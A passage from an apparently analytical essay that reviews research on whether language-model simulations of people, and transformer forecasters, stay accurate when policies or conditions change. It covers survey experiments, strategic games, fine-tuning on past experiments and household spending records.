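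Spelling out the missing details creates a new problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the rival's price in a prompt about Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought the Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to rival prices. Telling the model about the experiment instead, including that the price was random and that the shopper didn't know this, reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model.

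Describing the experiment in the prompt also helped after fine-tuning on human answers. On a group of products left out of training, the average error in purchase probability was 0.134 when no prompt described the experiment and 0.113 when both the training and test prompts did. Adding irrelevant Amazon purchase records to the training data raised the error to 0.233 without the descriptions, but only to 0.120 with them. Developers who mix ordinary logs with experimental data should therefore label each type.

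In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), GPT-4o still produced the implausible demand curve when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Adding a step that made it first establish the context of the decision brought the curve into line with people's. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompting a simulated investor to be more cautious also activates unrelated concepts inside the model, which can distort its economic reasoning.

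Horton and colleagues reply that people also fill in details they aren't given. In their dishwasher simulation, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt gave no typical wage and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. A real manager with no information about typical wages would probably guess them from the applicants' requests. This is a fair point, but Gui and Toubia's human shoppers were missing the same details and still bought less at higher prices.

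Random assignment in a simulation doesn't isolate an intervention if the words that describe it also change the simulated person. For example, a prompt that describes an assistant as wrong 25% of the time might lead the model to imagine someone using a free app for trivial questions. That user might check the assistant's answers less often, whereas real users would check more. This problem undermines an advantage that people often claim for simulations. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Causal* that a simulated intervention is a true experiment within the simulated world, because the researcher decides when it happens. They do call such results "simulator-conditional", meaning that the results apply to real communities only as far as the simulator preserves people's responses to interventions.

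### Taxi routes with detours

Researchers have also tested whether models that don't simulate people still predict accurately when conditions change. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The models had to produce the turns between a starting point and a destination. One model was trained only on shortest routes, and 99% of the routes it produced were possible to drive.

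The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of turns, only 69% of the routes were valid, and at 10%, only 8% were. For a model trained on random walks, 74% of routes were valid even when 75% of turns were replaced at random. Both models looked excellent before the detours, but the second had trained on far more varied routes. A user simulator trained on logs from a single assistant is more like the first model.

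Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the wandering model's routes, but the result included streets that could not exist. They concluded that the model had not learned the real map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. The model was losing track of its position, especially when it had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training but 5.4% of one of the tests. Strengthening the model's internal signal for its current position restored much of its performance.

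A user simulator could likewise have a good account of people's motives but fail to apply it properly in unfamiliar conditions. Horton and colleagues think clear instructions can reduce this risk, just as a driver who knows the traffic rules and can see the next junction doesn't need to have memorised the city. They also doubt that narrowly trained models tell us much about the most capable general ones.

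### A simulated economy under a new policy rule

In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas tested the Lucas critique more directly. They trained a transformer on data generated from many versions of a New Keynesian model, a standard theoretical economy in which people look ahead and a central bank sets interest rates. They then tested the transformer on versions with settings it had not seen, including a different policy regime.

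The transformer tracked output, inflation and interest rates closely. It usually got the rough size and initial direction of the response to a sudden shock right, but the response it predicted fluctuated too much along the way and sometimes changed sign. A simple equation of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the transformer's mean squared forecasting error. Gupta and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the practical force of the critique for nearby policy changes but do not eliminate it. The blog post *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* describes the result as a welcome sign that structure can be learned from data.

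The test was easier than it first appeared, because the transformer was given the economy's true parameters and shocks, which no real forecaster knows. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a reply on another blog, pointed this out. The test economies also came from the same range as the training ones, and when Apoorva Lal tried parameters further outside that range, the predictions got worse. Gupta and Imas later trained a version that was given only the outcomes, and it beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. The reply objected that the filter had only one history to learn from, while the transformer had many.

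Lucas could have accepted much of this result, because the transformer had data from many clear policy rules. Developers rarely have comparable data, since most have logs from only a few assistants.

Simulated data can fill some of the gap. Chib and Tan (2025), in a paper with the same title as that reply, trained a transformer on real economic data mixed with data generated by a theoretical model. According to the reply, the transformer correctly predicted that near-zero interest rates would persist, but it predicted extreme deflation with high confidence when the largest inflation surge since the 1980s arrived.

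### Economic models and black boxes in new settings

Economists often assume that a model with explicit motives will predict better in new conditions than a black box, a flexible method that fits patterns without economic theory. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 44 groups of people who had put a price on simple lotteries. Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the economic models in 38 of the 44 cases. The researchers then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group. For the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many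 decision trees.

In one of their examples, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery. An economic model uses that $3 valuation to estimate how much people dislike risk. The next lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The economic model predicts about $10.80, while the tree still predicts $3.

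The economic models lost this advantage when the lotteries stayed nearly the same and only the people changed. Across 30 groups from different countries, all the methods transferred about equally well. A theory of lotteries explains how a person values a lottery based on its prizes and odds, but not why people in one country are more cautious than those in another. Likewise, an economic model of users would help predict their behavior with a different assistant only if it included the relevant feature of the assistant. The account of checking in the previous section includes such a feature, the error rate.

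A language model is a black box, but it has read about many kinds of lottery and about the theories. The random forest's disadvantage shrank when it was trained on three groups instead of one, which suggests that broader training data can partly replace theory. Theory and black-box learning can also be combined. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, a neural network trained first on data from an economic model and then on real data priced financial options much better than either approach alone.

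### What each side predicts

Both sides expect simulations to survive small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the economists Leeper and Zha, who argue that people take a long time to notice a modest change in policy and meanwhile behave as before. A successful test on a slightly different assistant is therefore weak evidence for either side.

For larger changes, the optimists predict that a simulator will stay accurate if its prompt describes the new conditions clearly and the subject is common in text. They expect better models and prompts to keep reducing the remaining errors. The critics predict that accuracy under the old conditions will be a poor guide to accuracy under the new ones, and that errors will grow the more the conditions differ. They also expect a small amount of data from the new conditions to improve accuracy more than a large amount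 from the old ones.

The pattern of errors can also show which objection applies. In the earlier invented example, an assistant's error rate rises from 5% to 25%.

| | Answers checked on the first day | Answers checked two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 70% |
| Simulator that responds as people do | 20% | 70% |
| Simulator that repeats old habits | 20% | 20% |
| Simulator that reasons like a fully informed user | 70% | 70% |

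A trial conducted only after two months would not expose a simulator that is too well informed, nor would a one-day trial expose one that repeats old habits. If the problem is instead unstated context, the simulated figure should change when the developer tells the model that an experimenter set the error rate at random. All these comparisons need counterfactual validation against human results that are absent from the model's training text.

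## Tests against randomised experiments

Randomised experiments provide many human results to check simulations against, including some published after a model's training text ended. In these experiments, researchers choose at random who receives an intervention. Suppose a charity wants to know whether a letter about a local family raises donations. People who read the letter may give more only because generous people are more likely to read letters from charities. If the charity instead sends the letter to a random half of its mailing list, the two halves will be alike on average in generosity, income and everything else. Any difference in giving that is too big to be chance must come from the letter.

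Write $\bar{Y}_1$ for the average gift in the group with the letter and $\bar{Y}_0$ for the average in the group without it. The difference between them estimates the treatment effect. A simulation of the same experiment produces its own averages, $\bar{S}_1$ and $\bar{S}_0$, with errors $b_1 = \bar{S}_1 - \bar{Y}_1$ and $b_0 = \bar{S}_0 - \bar{Y}_0$. Its error on the effect is

$$(\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0) - (\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0) = b_1 - b_0.$$

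If the simulation is off by the same amount on both averages, the errors cancel. The simulation in the earlier advertising example could therefore overstate support by 20 points and still get the advertisement's effect right.

An experiment comes closer than a poll to addressing Lucas's question, because the researcher changes something and records how people respond. How close it comes depends on the size of the change and how long people have to adjust.

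### Seventy survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest favourable test of simulated respondents. The test covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the material that each experimental group had read and prompted it to simulate many kinds of Americans answering the same questions. They then predicted each effect by subtracting one group's average simulated answer from another's.

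GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and real effects lie exactly on an upward-sloping straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The correlation also stayed high in the final version for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff. So GPT-4 wasn't just recalling results, although it had presumably read about many similar experiments.

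The simulated effects were consistently too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the findings. He also notes that averaging the simulated predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that GPT-4 predicted somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a second test on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower than in the first test across the 606 effects, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Interventions in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome and often have similar effects, so ranking them is harder than telling a strong intervention on one subject from a weak one on another.

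Small effects can also make a simulation look better than it is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined a check that counts a simulated effect as correct if it is close enough to the human one. They set the margin at 0.20 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical distance of people's answers from the average. In a reanalysis of 70 experiments, 72% of GPT-4's passes were on comparisons where a forecast of no effect would also have passed. But GPT-4 passed 16 comparisons that the forecast of no effect failed, compared with the 1.58 expected by chance if the simulated people had ignored the interventions. The simulated people were therefore responding to the interventions, but the total number of passes greatly exaggerates the evidence for this.

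Simulations seem to do worse when the effect of one thing depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 replication of 154 psychology experiments, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions matter a great deal for testing AI assistants. For example, a warning label might make people much more careful with an assistant that has already misled them but have no effect on people who trust it. A simulator that reproduces only the label's average effect would underestimate the change in the first group and overestimate it in the second.

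### The right order and the wrong size

A simulation can rank interventions almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the size of their effects. In this invented example, a health service simulates four reminder messages before sending any. The effects are percentage-point increases in vaccination.

| Message | Real effect | Simulated effect | Error | Simulated effect, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
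| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between the real and simulated effects is 0.98, and the simulation correctly identifies D as the best message. But its average error is 3 points, the same error the health service would get by assuming that none of the messages works. The correlation doesn't reflect this error because it doesn't depend on the scale of the effects. If every simulated effect were ten times larger, the correlation would still be 0.98.

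Whether the exaggeration matters depends on the decision. A health service that will send one message regardless would correctly choose D from the simulated results. But if a message is worth its cost only when it raises vaccination by at least 4.5 points, relying on the simulation would also lead the service to approve B and C, which actually fall short.

Halving the simulated effects reduces the average error to a quarter of a point and leaves only D above the threshold. The correction works here because the exaggeration is about the same for all four messages. In practice, someone has to estimate the correction factor from human data, and the estimate is a reduced-form number, like the checking rate in the earlier example. A factor of two found with GPT-4 on American survey experiments may not hold for a newer model, or for people who have used an assistant for several months.

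A model's predictions can also correlate highly with results across many studies but rank the treatments within each study poorly. For example, messages about abortion might shift opinion by 0 to 2 points, while messages about an unfamiliar product might shift it by 8 to 12. A model that predicted only that opinions on abortion are harder to change would have a high overall correlation, but it couldn't predict which of two messages about abortion works better. A developer choosing between two versions of one assistant needs the within-study ranking.

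### Games with rules nobody has seen

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested simulated people under many rules. They started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number a person picks therefore depends on how many steps ahead they think.

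Manning and Horton wrote prompts for GPT-4o that described different depths of strategic reasoning. They chose the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the answers of fewer than 200 real players in a number-picking game, then tested it on variants of the game. They did the same with prompts that had no basis in theory, such as historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types and instructions to pick a particular number. These sometimes matched the players in one variant but failed in others. For example, GPT-4o can still think two steps ahead in a game that only goes up to 10, where an instruction to pick 17 is useless. On four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the mixture based on reasoning had 53% to 73% less prediction error than GPT-4o without special prompts.

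For a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games by varying the permitted numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. In one game, players choose a number between 5 and 14, receive two points less than their number, and each get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly six. Almost none of these games can have been in the training text. Months after fixing the prompts, the researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each, of whom 4,249 remained in the analysis.

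They then compared how much probability each method had given to the numbers people actually chose. The table shows the average advantage of the simulated players with reasoning prompts.

| Compared with | Probability given to people's real choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 times as much |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, in which players think different numbers of steps ahead | 1.48 times as much |
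| Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone | 1.38 times as much |
| Equal probability for every permitted number | 1.22 times as much |

The prompts clearly helped, beating plain GPT-4o in 71.5% of the games. But the last row shows that the comparison methods were weak. Dividing 1.54 by 1.22 gives about 1.26, so treating every number as equally likely would have predicted people's choices better than GPT-4o did without the prompts. Even with the prompts, only 24% of people chose the number with the highest simulated probability, although most games offered many options.

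Because Manning and Horton drew their games at random, they can extend their averages to all 883,320 games in the set, including those nobody played. The averages may not hold for games outside that set. An AI developer could copy the method by listing the error rates, response times and tones that future assistants might have, drawing some combinations at random and testing those with people. This would specify the class of interventions the simulator covers, as Heckman's account of structural relationships requires.

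### Training on past experiments

Manning and Horton left the language model unchanged, but Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). They used SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained the models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

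The main measure was how far simulated answers would have to move along the response scale to match the real ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average distance for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, was 0.205 before fine-tuning, about the same as for answers picked uniformly at random. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.151, which is 26% lower than before and 13% lower than GPT-4o's 0.174. The conference abstract gives these improvements as 36% and 15%, but 26% and 13% match the detailed results.

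The gain was much larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, another small model, on three-quarters of the conditions across the experiments and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. When they left out a quarter of the outcome questions instead, the distance fell by 49%.

Both results concern the spread of answers within one condition, so neither directly measures treatment effects. Suppose the charity's letter raises the average gift from £10 to £11. A model that had learned the real gifts without the letter could repeat them for the group with the letter. Its average would be only £1 too low, but it would predict no effect. The 71% gain may therefore come partly from learning how people answer a given question, regardless of what they read beforehand. Kolluri and colleagues think the model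 learned how the conditions changed people's answers. This is possible, but comparing predicted with real differences between conditions would test it better.

Fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse at guessing individual answers, lowering its accuracy score from 72.9% to 69.5%. This may not be a fault, because guessing the middle of the scale can score well even when nobody gave that answer. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 5, always guessing 3 avoids large errors. In 30% of the test experiments, always guessing the middle of the scale scored better on individual accuracy than drawing at random from the real answers.

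### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change against no intervention. For example, some participants read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by a task through which participants could have up to eight trees planted.

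Li and Ji gave three language models a profile of each participant, including age, education, possessions and political views, and the text of any intervention the participant had received. They compared the models with two kinds of regression, statistical formulas that predict an outcome from a weighted sum of traits. Errors below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average error on individual answers | Average error on treatment effects |
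|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, plain prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, with examples of real answers | 22.8 to 25.0 | Worse than the plain prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, reasoning from a psychological theory | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

With the plain prompt, the language models' average error on individual answers was 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their error on treatment effects was 2.10 times that of the regressions. Someone who checked only the individual answers would have concluded that the two methods were about equally good.

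Choosing a prompt by the same standard made the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts by simulating people who had received no intervention, as a company might before it has any experimental results. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that showed the model how six similar people had answered. In the full experiment, this prompt increased the error on treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The prompt did badly even though its examples came from the simulated person's experimental group, and so included some real answers from people who had received the intervention.

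A second prompt asked the model to infer a person's values and sense of obligation before predicting their answer. This reduced the error on treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently improve individual answers, so a company choosing prompts by how realistic those answers were could easily have rejected it. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers and accuracy on effects were only weakly correlated (0.10). Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between these two kinds of accuracy in experiments covering 12 and 27 countries.

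Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to each experimental group, using 80% of the real answers in that group. The regressions therefore drew on answers from people who had received the intervention, while the language models with the plain prompt were given only its text. The factor of 2.10 shows how much accuracy was lost by simulating the experiment instead of running it. A regression like this can't predict responses to an intervention that nobody has tried.

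The estimates of the real effects are also imprecise, because Li and Ji calculated them separately for each country, with only about 80 people per group in the average country. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about 4 points. Some of the error in every row of the table is therefore probably noise in the human data.

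The language models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three were small and cheap even when they were new, and they are far behind the best models of late 2026. Better models might well have smaller errors, but a company still couldn't tell whether they did by checking only whether individual answers look right.

Li and Ji trace part of the problem to an overly strong link between belief and action in the simulations. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the psychological theory. The simulated people acted on their opinions more consistently than real people, many of whom care about the climate but don't do the work, or do it for other reasons.

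This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that tied belief and action most closely also gave the most accurate effects overall. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour separately increased the error on action for all three interventions that Li and Ji tried. They also rewrote the message about scientific consensus so that it argued against action on climate change. This reduced the overestimated effects on belief and policy support by about 4 points each, as expected if the model's predictions depended on the argument. The predictions for tree planting didn't show this pattern. The model seemed to capture how a message changes opinions but not how it gets people to act.

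These results are compatible with the high correlation that Ashokkumar and colleagues found. Their experiments were American surveys, and they mainly measured whether larger predicted effects went with larger real ones. Li and Ji measured how many points each prediction was off by, separately for 62 countries, and included an outcome that took effort. They recommend using simulated effects to narrow down a list of candidate interventions before testing the best ones on people. Narrowing the list requires only a roughly correct ranking.

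### Forecasting the effect directly

A researcher can also ask a model directly what an experiment will find, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested this by giving language models with no internet access the plans that economists had registered before their studies. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all reporting randomised experiments, whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

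For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the median error would be 0.8 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and an average of 0.122.

Many of the real effects were close to zero, so a small error alone would prove little. Vivalt also compared the models with a forecast of no effect, using squared errors, which count large misses more heavily. After an adjustment for noise in the human results, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 62% lower than the zero forecast's and 55% lower than that of the other papers' average.

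The newer models also forecast the size of effects much more accurately than GPT-4 had with simulated respondents. Each extra unit of forecast effect corresponded to 0.86 units of real effect for GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If every forecast were twice the real effect, the figure would be 0.5. The models, the method and the experiments all differed from the earlier work, so the improvement could come from better models, from asking for the effect directly or from the choice of experiments. Running both methods with the same model on the same experiments would separate these explanations.

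Vivalt asked the models for a range as well as a single number. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A developer can use the ranges to decide which predictions to check with people. A simulated population doesn't by itself indicate which predictions are likely to have large errors. Adding more simulated people makes its average more precise, but no more accurate if they all make the same mistake.

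The sample over-represents experiments that are easy to forecast. Vivalt needed detailed plans and results that matched them closely, and only about a tenth of the 14,103 original questions passed all the checks. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans. Economists also tend to test interventions they have some reason to expect will work, while a developer may need to know about a side effect nobody has thought of.

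Direct forecasts can't replace user simulators in every test. A forecast might predict that a new assistant will make people check fewer answers, but it doesn't produce the next message for the assistant to reply to. Developers could still compare the forecast with the simulated conversations. If one shows checking rising and the other shows it falling, at least one of them is wrong.

### Policies that had surprising results

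Good average accuracy could come from common sense, since most interventions do roughly what people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) sorts 40 published findings about policies by whether the result was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one of the counter-intuitive cases, day-care centres started fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could pay for. Records from before the fine could not have shown how parents would respond to it, which is the kind of failure Lucas warned about.

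He ran 8,000 trials with four models and five prompts. In 26 of the cases, the models had to say whether an outcome rose, fell or did not change significantly. They were right 68.2% of the time on obvious cases and 69% on counter-intuitive ones, so surprising results were not harder overall. Accuracy varied much more between models. On the counter-intuitive cases, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% and the older GPT-4.1 only 43.2%. Random guessing would score 33%.

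Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious cases but only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. He suggests that the reasoning often starts from the intuitive answer and never fully moves away from it. That may be right, but only eight counter-intuitive cases used the three-way question, so a couple of unusual cases could have changed the result substantially. Telling the models to act as an experienced econometrician reduced accuracy on the three-way questions from 72% to 53%, mostly because they answered too often that nothing had changed.

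The benchmark deliberately uses well-known studies, not all of them randomised experiments. The studies were probably in the training data, so a model could answer correctly by recalling the published result. However, accuracy had no clear relationship with how often a study had been cited, and the models were right about the famous day-care fines only 39% of the time. The benchmark shows that models can fail to apply what they have probably read. It doesn't test how they would do with a new, surprising policy, and it measures only whether they predict the direction of an effect, not its size.

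### What short experiments leave out

In most of the survey experiments, participants read a short text and immediately answered questions about it. This suits a language model, which can read the same text. Li and Ji got better estimates for interventions that relied on social norms than for exercises in which participants imagined their own future, where much of the effect presumably came from thoughts that were never in the prompt. An assistant that interrupts people, loses their work or keeps them waiting would be even harder to describe in a prompt.

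The outcomes were also mostly self-reports, such as opinions and intentions. In Li and Ji's experiment, where people could also act, the language models' errors on individual answers were around 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support but more than 40 points for tree planting. Some of Vivalt's economics experiments measured behaviour, including whether visitors to a shop bought something. Forecasts of those results are better evidence about what people do, though not about whether simulated people would do the same.

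A short experiment gives people almost no time to learn, while the users in the earlier invented example had up to two months to adjust to a less reliable assistant. A survey experiment could tell people about the higher error rate and ask how often they would check, but it would record their reaction to a description. A simulator could predict those answers perfectly and still be wrong about how often users check, both on the first day and in the second month. Manning and Horton's players each chose one number without seeing any result first, so the study measured how people approach unfamiliar rules, not what they do once they know them.

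Most experiments also treat too few people for anyone else to react. If a hundred job applicants use an AI assistant to write their cover letters, they may get more interviews than applicants who don't. If every applicant uses one, employers may stop paying attention to cover letters, which would remove the advantage. A simulator that correctly predicts the first result may still fail to predict the second. Household records from before and after a policy change cover months of adjustment and reflect the reactions of employers, shops and neighbours, although the households affected are seldom chosen at random.

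## Tests against household records when policy changed

The US government sent tax rebates to households in 2001 and stimulus payments in 2008. Both times, a national spending survey was already interviewing thousands of families every three months and added questions about the payments. Its records show what a family spent before and after the money arrived. Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, tested language models on these records and on data from five other American surveys.

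HouseholdBench has 32 prediction tasks based on 21.7 million observations. In each task, a model receives a household's traits, its recent behaviour and the state of the economy, and predicts a survey answer, such as how much the household spent over the last three months or whether an unemployed person will have a job next month. Eighteen tasks concern ordinary behaviour. The other fourteen, which Huang and colleagues call policy-response tasks, add an outside event, such as a rebate, a job loss or a change in unemployment insurance. They tested 13 models on up to 200 observations per task, including eight commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and five open models that anyone can download.

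### Error relative to a forecast of no change

Many household figures change slowly, so a model can look accurate by repeating the last known value. Huang and colleagues therefore divide each model's error by the error of a forecast that does exactly this. If household $i$ reported $y_i$, the model predicted $m_i$ and the no-change forecast was $b_i$, the relative error over $n$ households is

$$\frac{|m_1 - y_1| + |m_2 - y_2| + \cdots + |m_n - y_n|}{|b_1 - y_1| + |b_2 - y_2| + \cdots + |b_n - y_n|}.$$

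Suppose a family spent $5,000 last quarter and $5,400 this quarter. A forecast of no change is off by $400. A model's relative error is its own error divided by that $400, so a value below 1 means the model beat the no-change forecast. A model that predicts $5,300 is off by $100, for a relative error of 0.25, and a model that predicts $6,000 is off by $600, for a relative error of 1.5.

The table shows how far several methods reduced the error on tasks with numeric answers.

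| Method | Reduction on ordinary tasks | Reduction on policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 11% | about 6% |
| XGBoost, trained on each task | about 16% | about 21% |

XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, came first overall, narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1. But Huang and colleagues split the data at random by calendar quarter, so XGBoost was trained on data about the 2001 rebates from families interviewed in other quarters of the same programme. No forecaster of a new policy has such data. The language models had no training on the tasks.

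The best models did about as well when something had changed as when nothing had, but this is weaker evidence against Lucas than it first appears, because the rebate tasks score how much a family spent, not how much of its spending the rebate caused. A model can therefore beat the no-change forecast without capturing the effect of rebates. One 72-year-old woman in the survey spent $2,135 in one quarter, $22,364 in the next and $4,527 in the one after. The no-change forecast for that last quarter is $22,364, almost $18,000 too high. A model can do far better by predicting lower spending, simply because people seldom make such large purchases twice in a row.

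A rebate of $300 or $600 is small next to swings like these, so predictions that leave it out could still score well. Researchers could test the model more directly by running each prompt twice, with and without the sentence about the payment. The difference between the two predictions is the model's estimate of the rebate's effect. They could compare it with the difference in the survey between families that had received the money and similar families still waiting.

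### Which of the changes were real

The fourteen policy-response tasks cover very different kinds of change.

| What changed | What the model has to predict | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Spending after the 2001 rebates; spending after the 2008 payments; job status as the length of unemployment benefits varied between 2008 and 2014 | What people did |
| The household's own situation | Food spending after a job loss; earnings after a job loss; job status after a job loss; a partner's work and pay after the other partner's job loss; daily spending around Social Security payments | What people did |
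| Inflation | New inflation expectations after prices rose more or less than a person expected | What people believed |
| A question or an imagined situation in a survey | Use of a 10% income change; effects of tax and benefit changes; lowest acceptable wage; home purchases on different mortgage terms; chance of moving if the old mortgage rate came too | What people said they would want, do or feel |

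Only three of the fourteen tasks use records of what people did when a government changed its policy. The job-loss tasks also use records of real behavior, but a person who is laid off usually faces the same rules as those laid off before. In the terms used earlier for AI assistants, a layoff is a new input rather than a reason for new habits. A model that has learned how people generally cope with losing a job could therefore predict the next case without running into the Lucas critique.

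The survey questions come closer to testing a change of rules, but they record only what people say they would do. For example, homeowners estimated their chances of moving within three years if they could keep their current mortgage rate. A model that predicts these answers well has matched stated intentions, and nobody knows how many of the homeowners would really move.

### Overreaction to money and underreaction to unemployment

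The language models' largest overestimates were on the policy-response tasks, where they predicted stronger reactions than households reported. One task was to predict what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%. Simulated respondents in survey experiments also tended to react too strongly.

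This is a large error in predicting what people say they would do, but the error in predicting what they actually do may be smaller. Standard economic theory predicts that people will spend most of a permanent gain, because they can count on it every year. The models' answers may partly reflect this theory, or households may save less of a pay rise than they think they will. The survey question can't show which explanation is right. The rebate records could help, though they cover one-off payments, which people have more reason to save.

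On questions about jobs, the models erred in the opposite direction. One ordinary task was to predict whether an unemployed person would be employed, still unemployed or out of the labour force a month later. Only half of the people were still unemployed, but the same three models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. On five of the nine tasks with categorical answers, GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every person.

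Part of the problem is that the models had to give one answer. If everyone has a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding work and a 20% chance of giving up the search, the best single guess for each person is "unemployed". A forecaster who knows these odds will therefore predict that all 1,000 people in a group stay unemployed, when about 500 will. Drawing each answer at random according to the odds would give roughly the right totals. But real odds differ between people. Someone on a temporary layoff is more likely to return to work soon than someone who has been searching for a year, so a well-informed forecaster should not give nearly everyone the same answer.

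This error matters for simulating unemployment insurance. In the benefits task, the model is given the number of weeks of benefits available in the person's state that month. Longer benefits can keep people in the labour force, because claimants generally have to keep looking for work. The three models identified none of the people who left the labour force, in this task or in the ordinary one. A model that never predicts such exits cannot show whether a change in benefits makes them more or less common.

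The models also predicted too much change in people's answers. In four ordinary tasks, people estimated probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job, that they had also estimated a month earlier. About 27% of these answers were identical to the earlier ones. No model beat the no-change forecast on the probability tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, errors on the unchanged answers outweighed the gains on the changed ones.

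### What training on ordinary behaviour carried over

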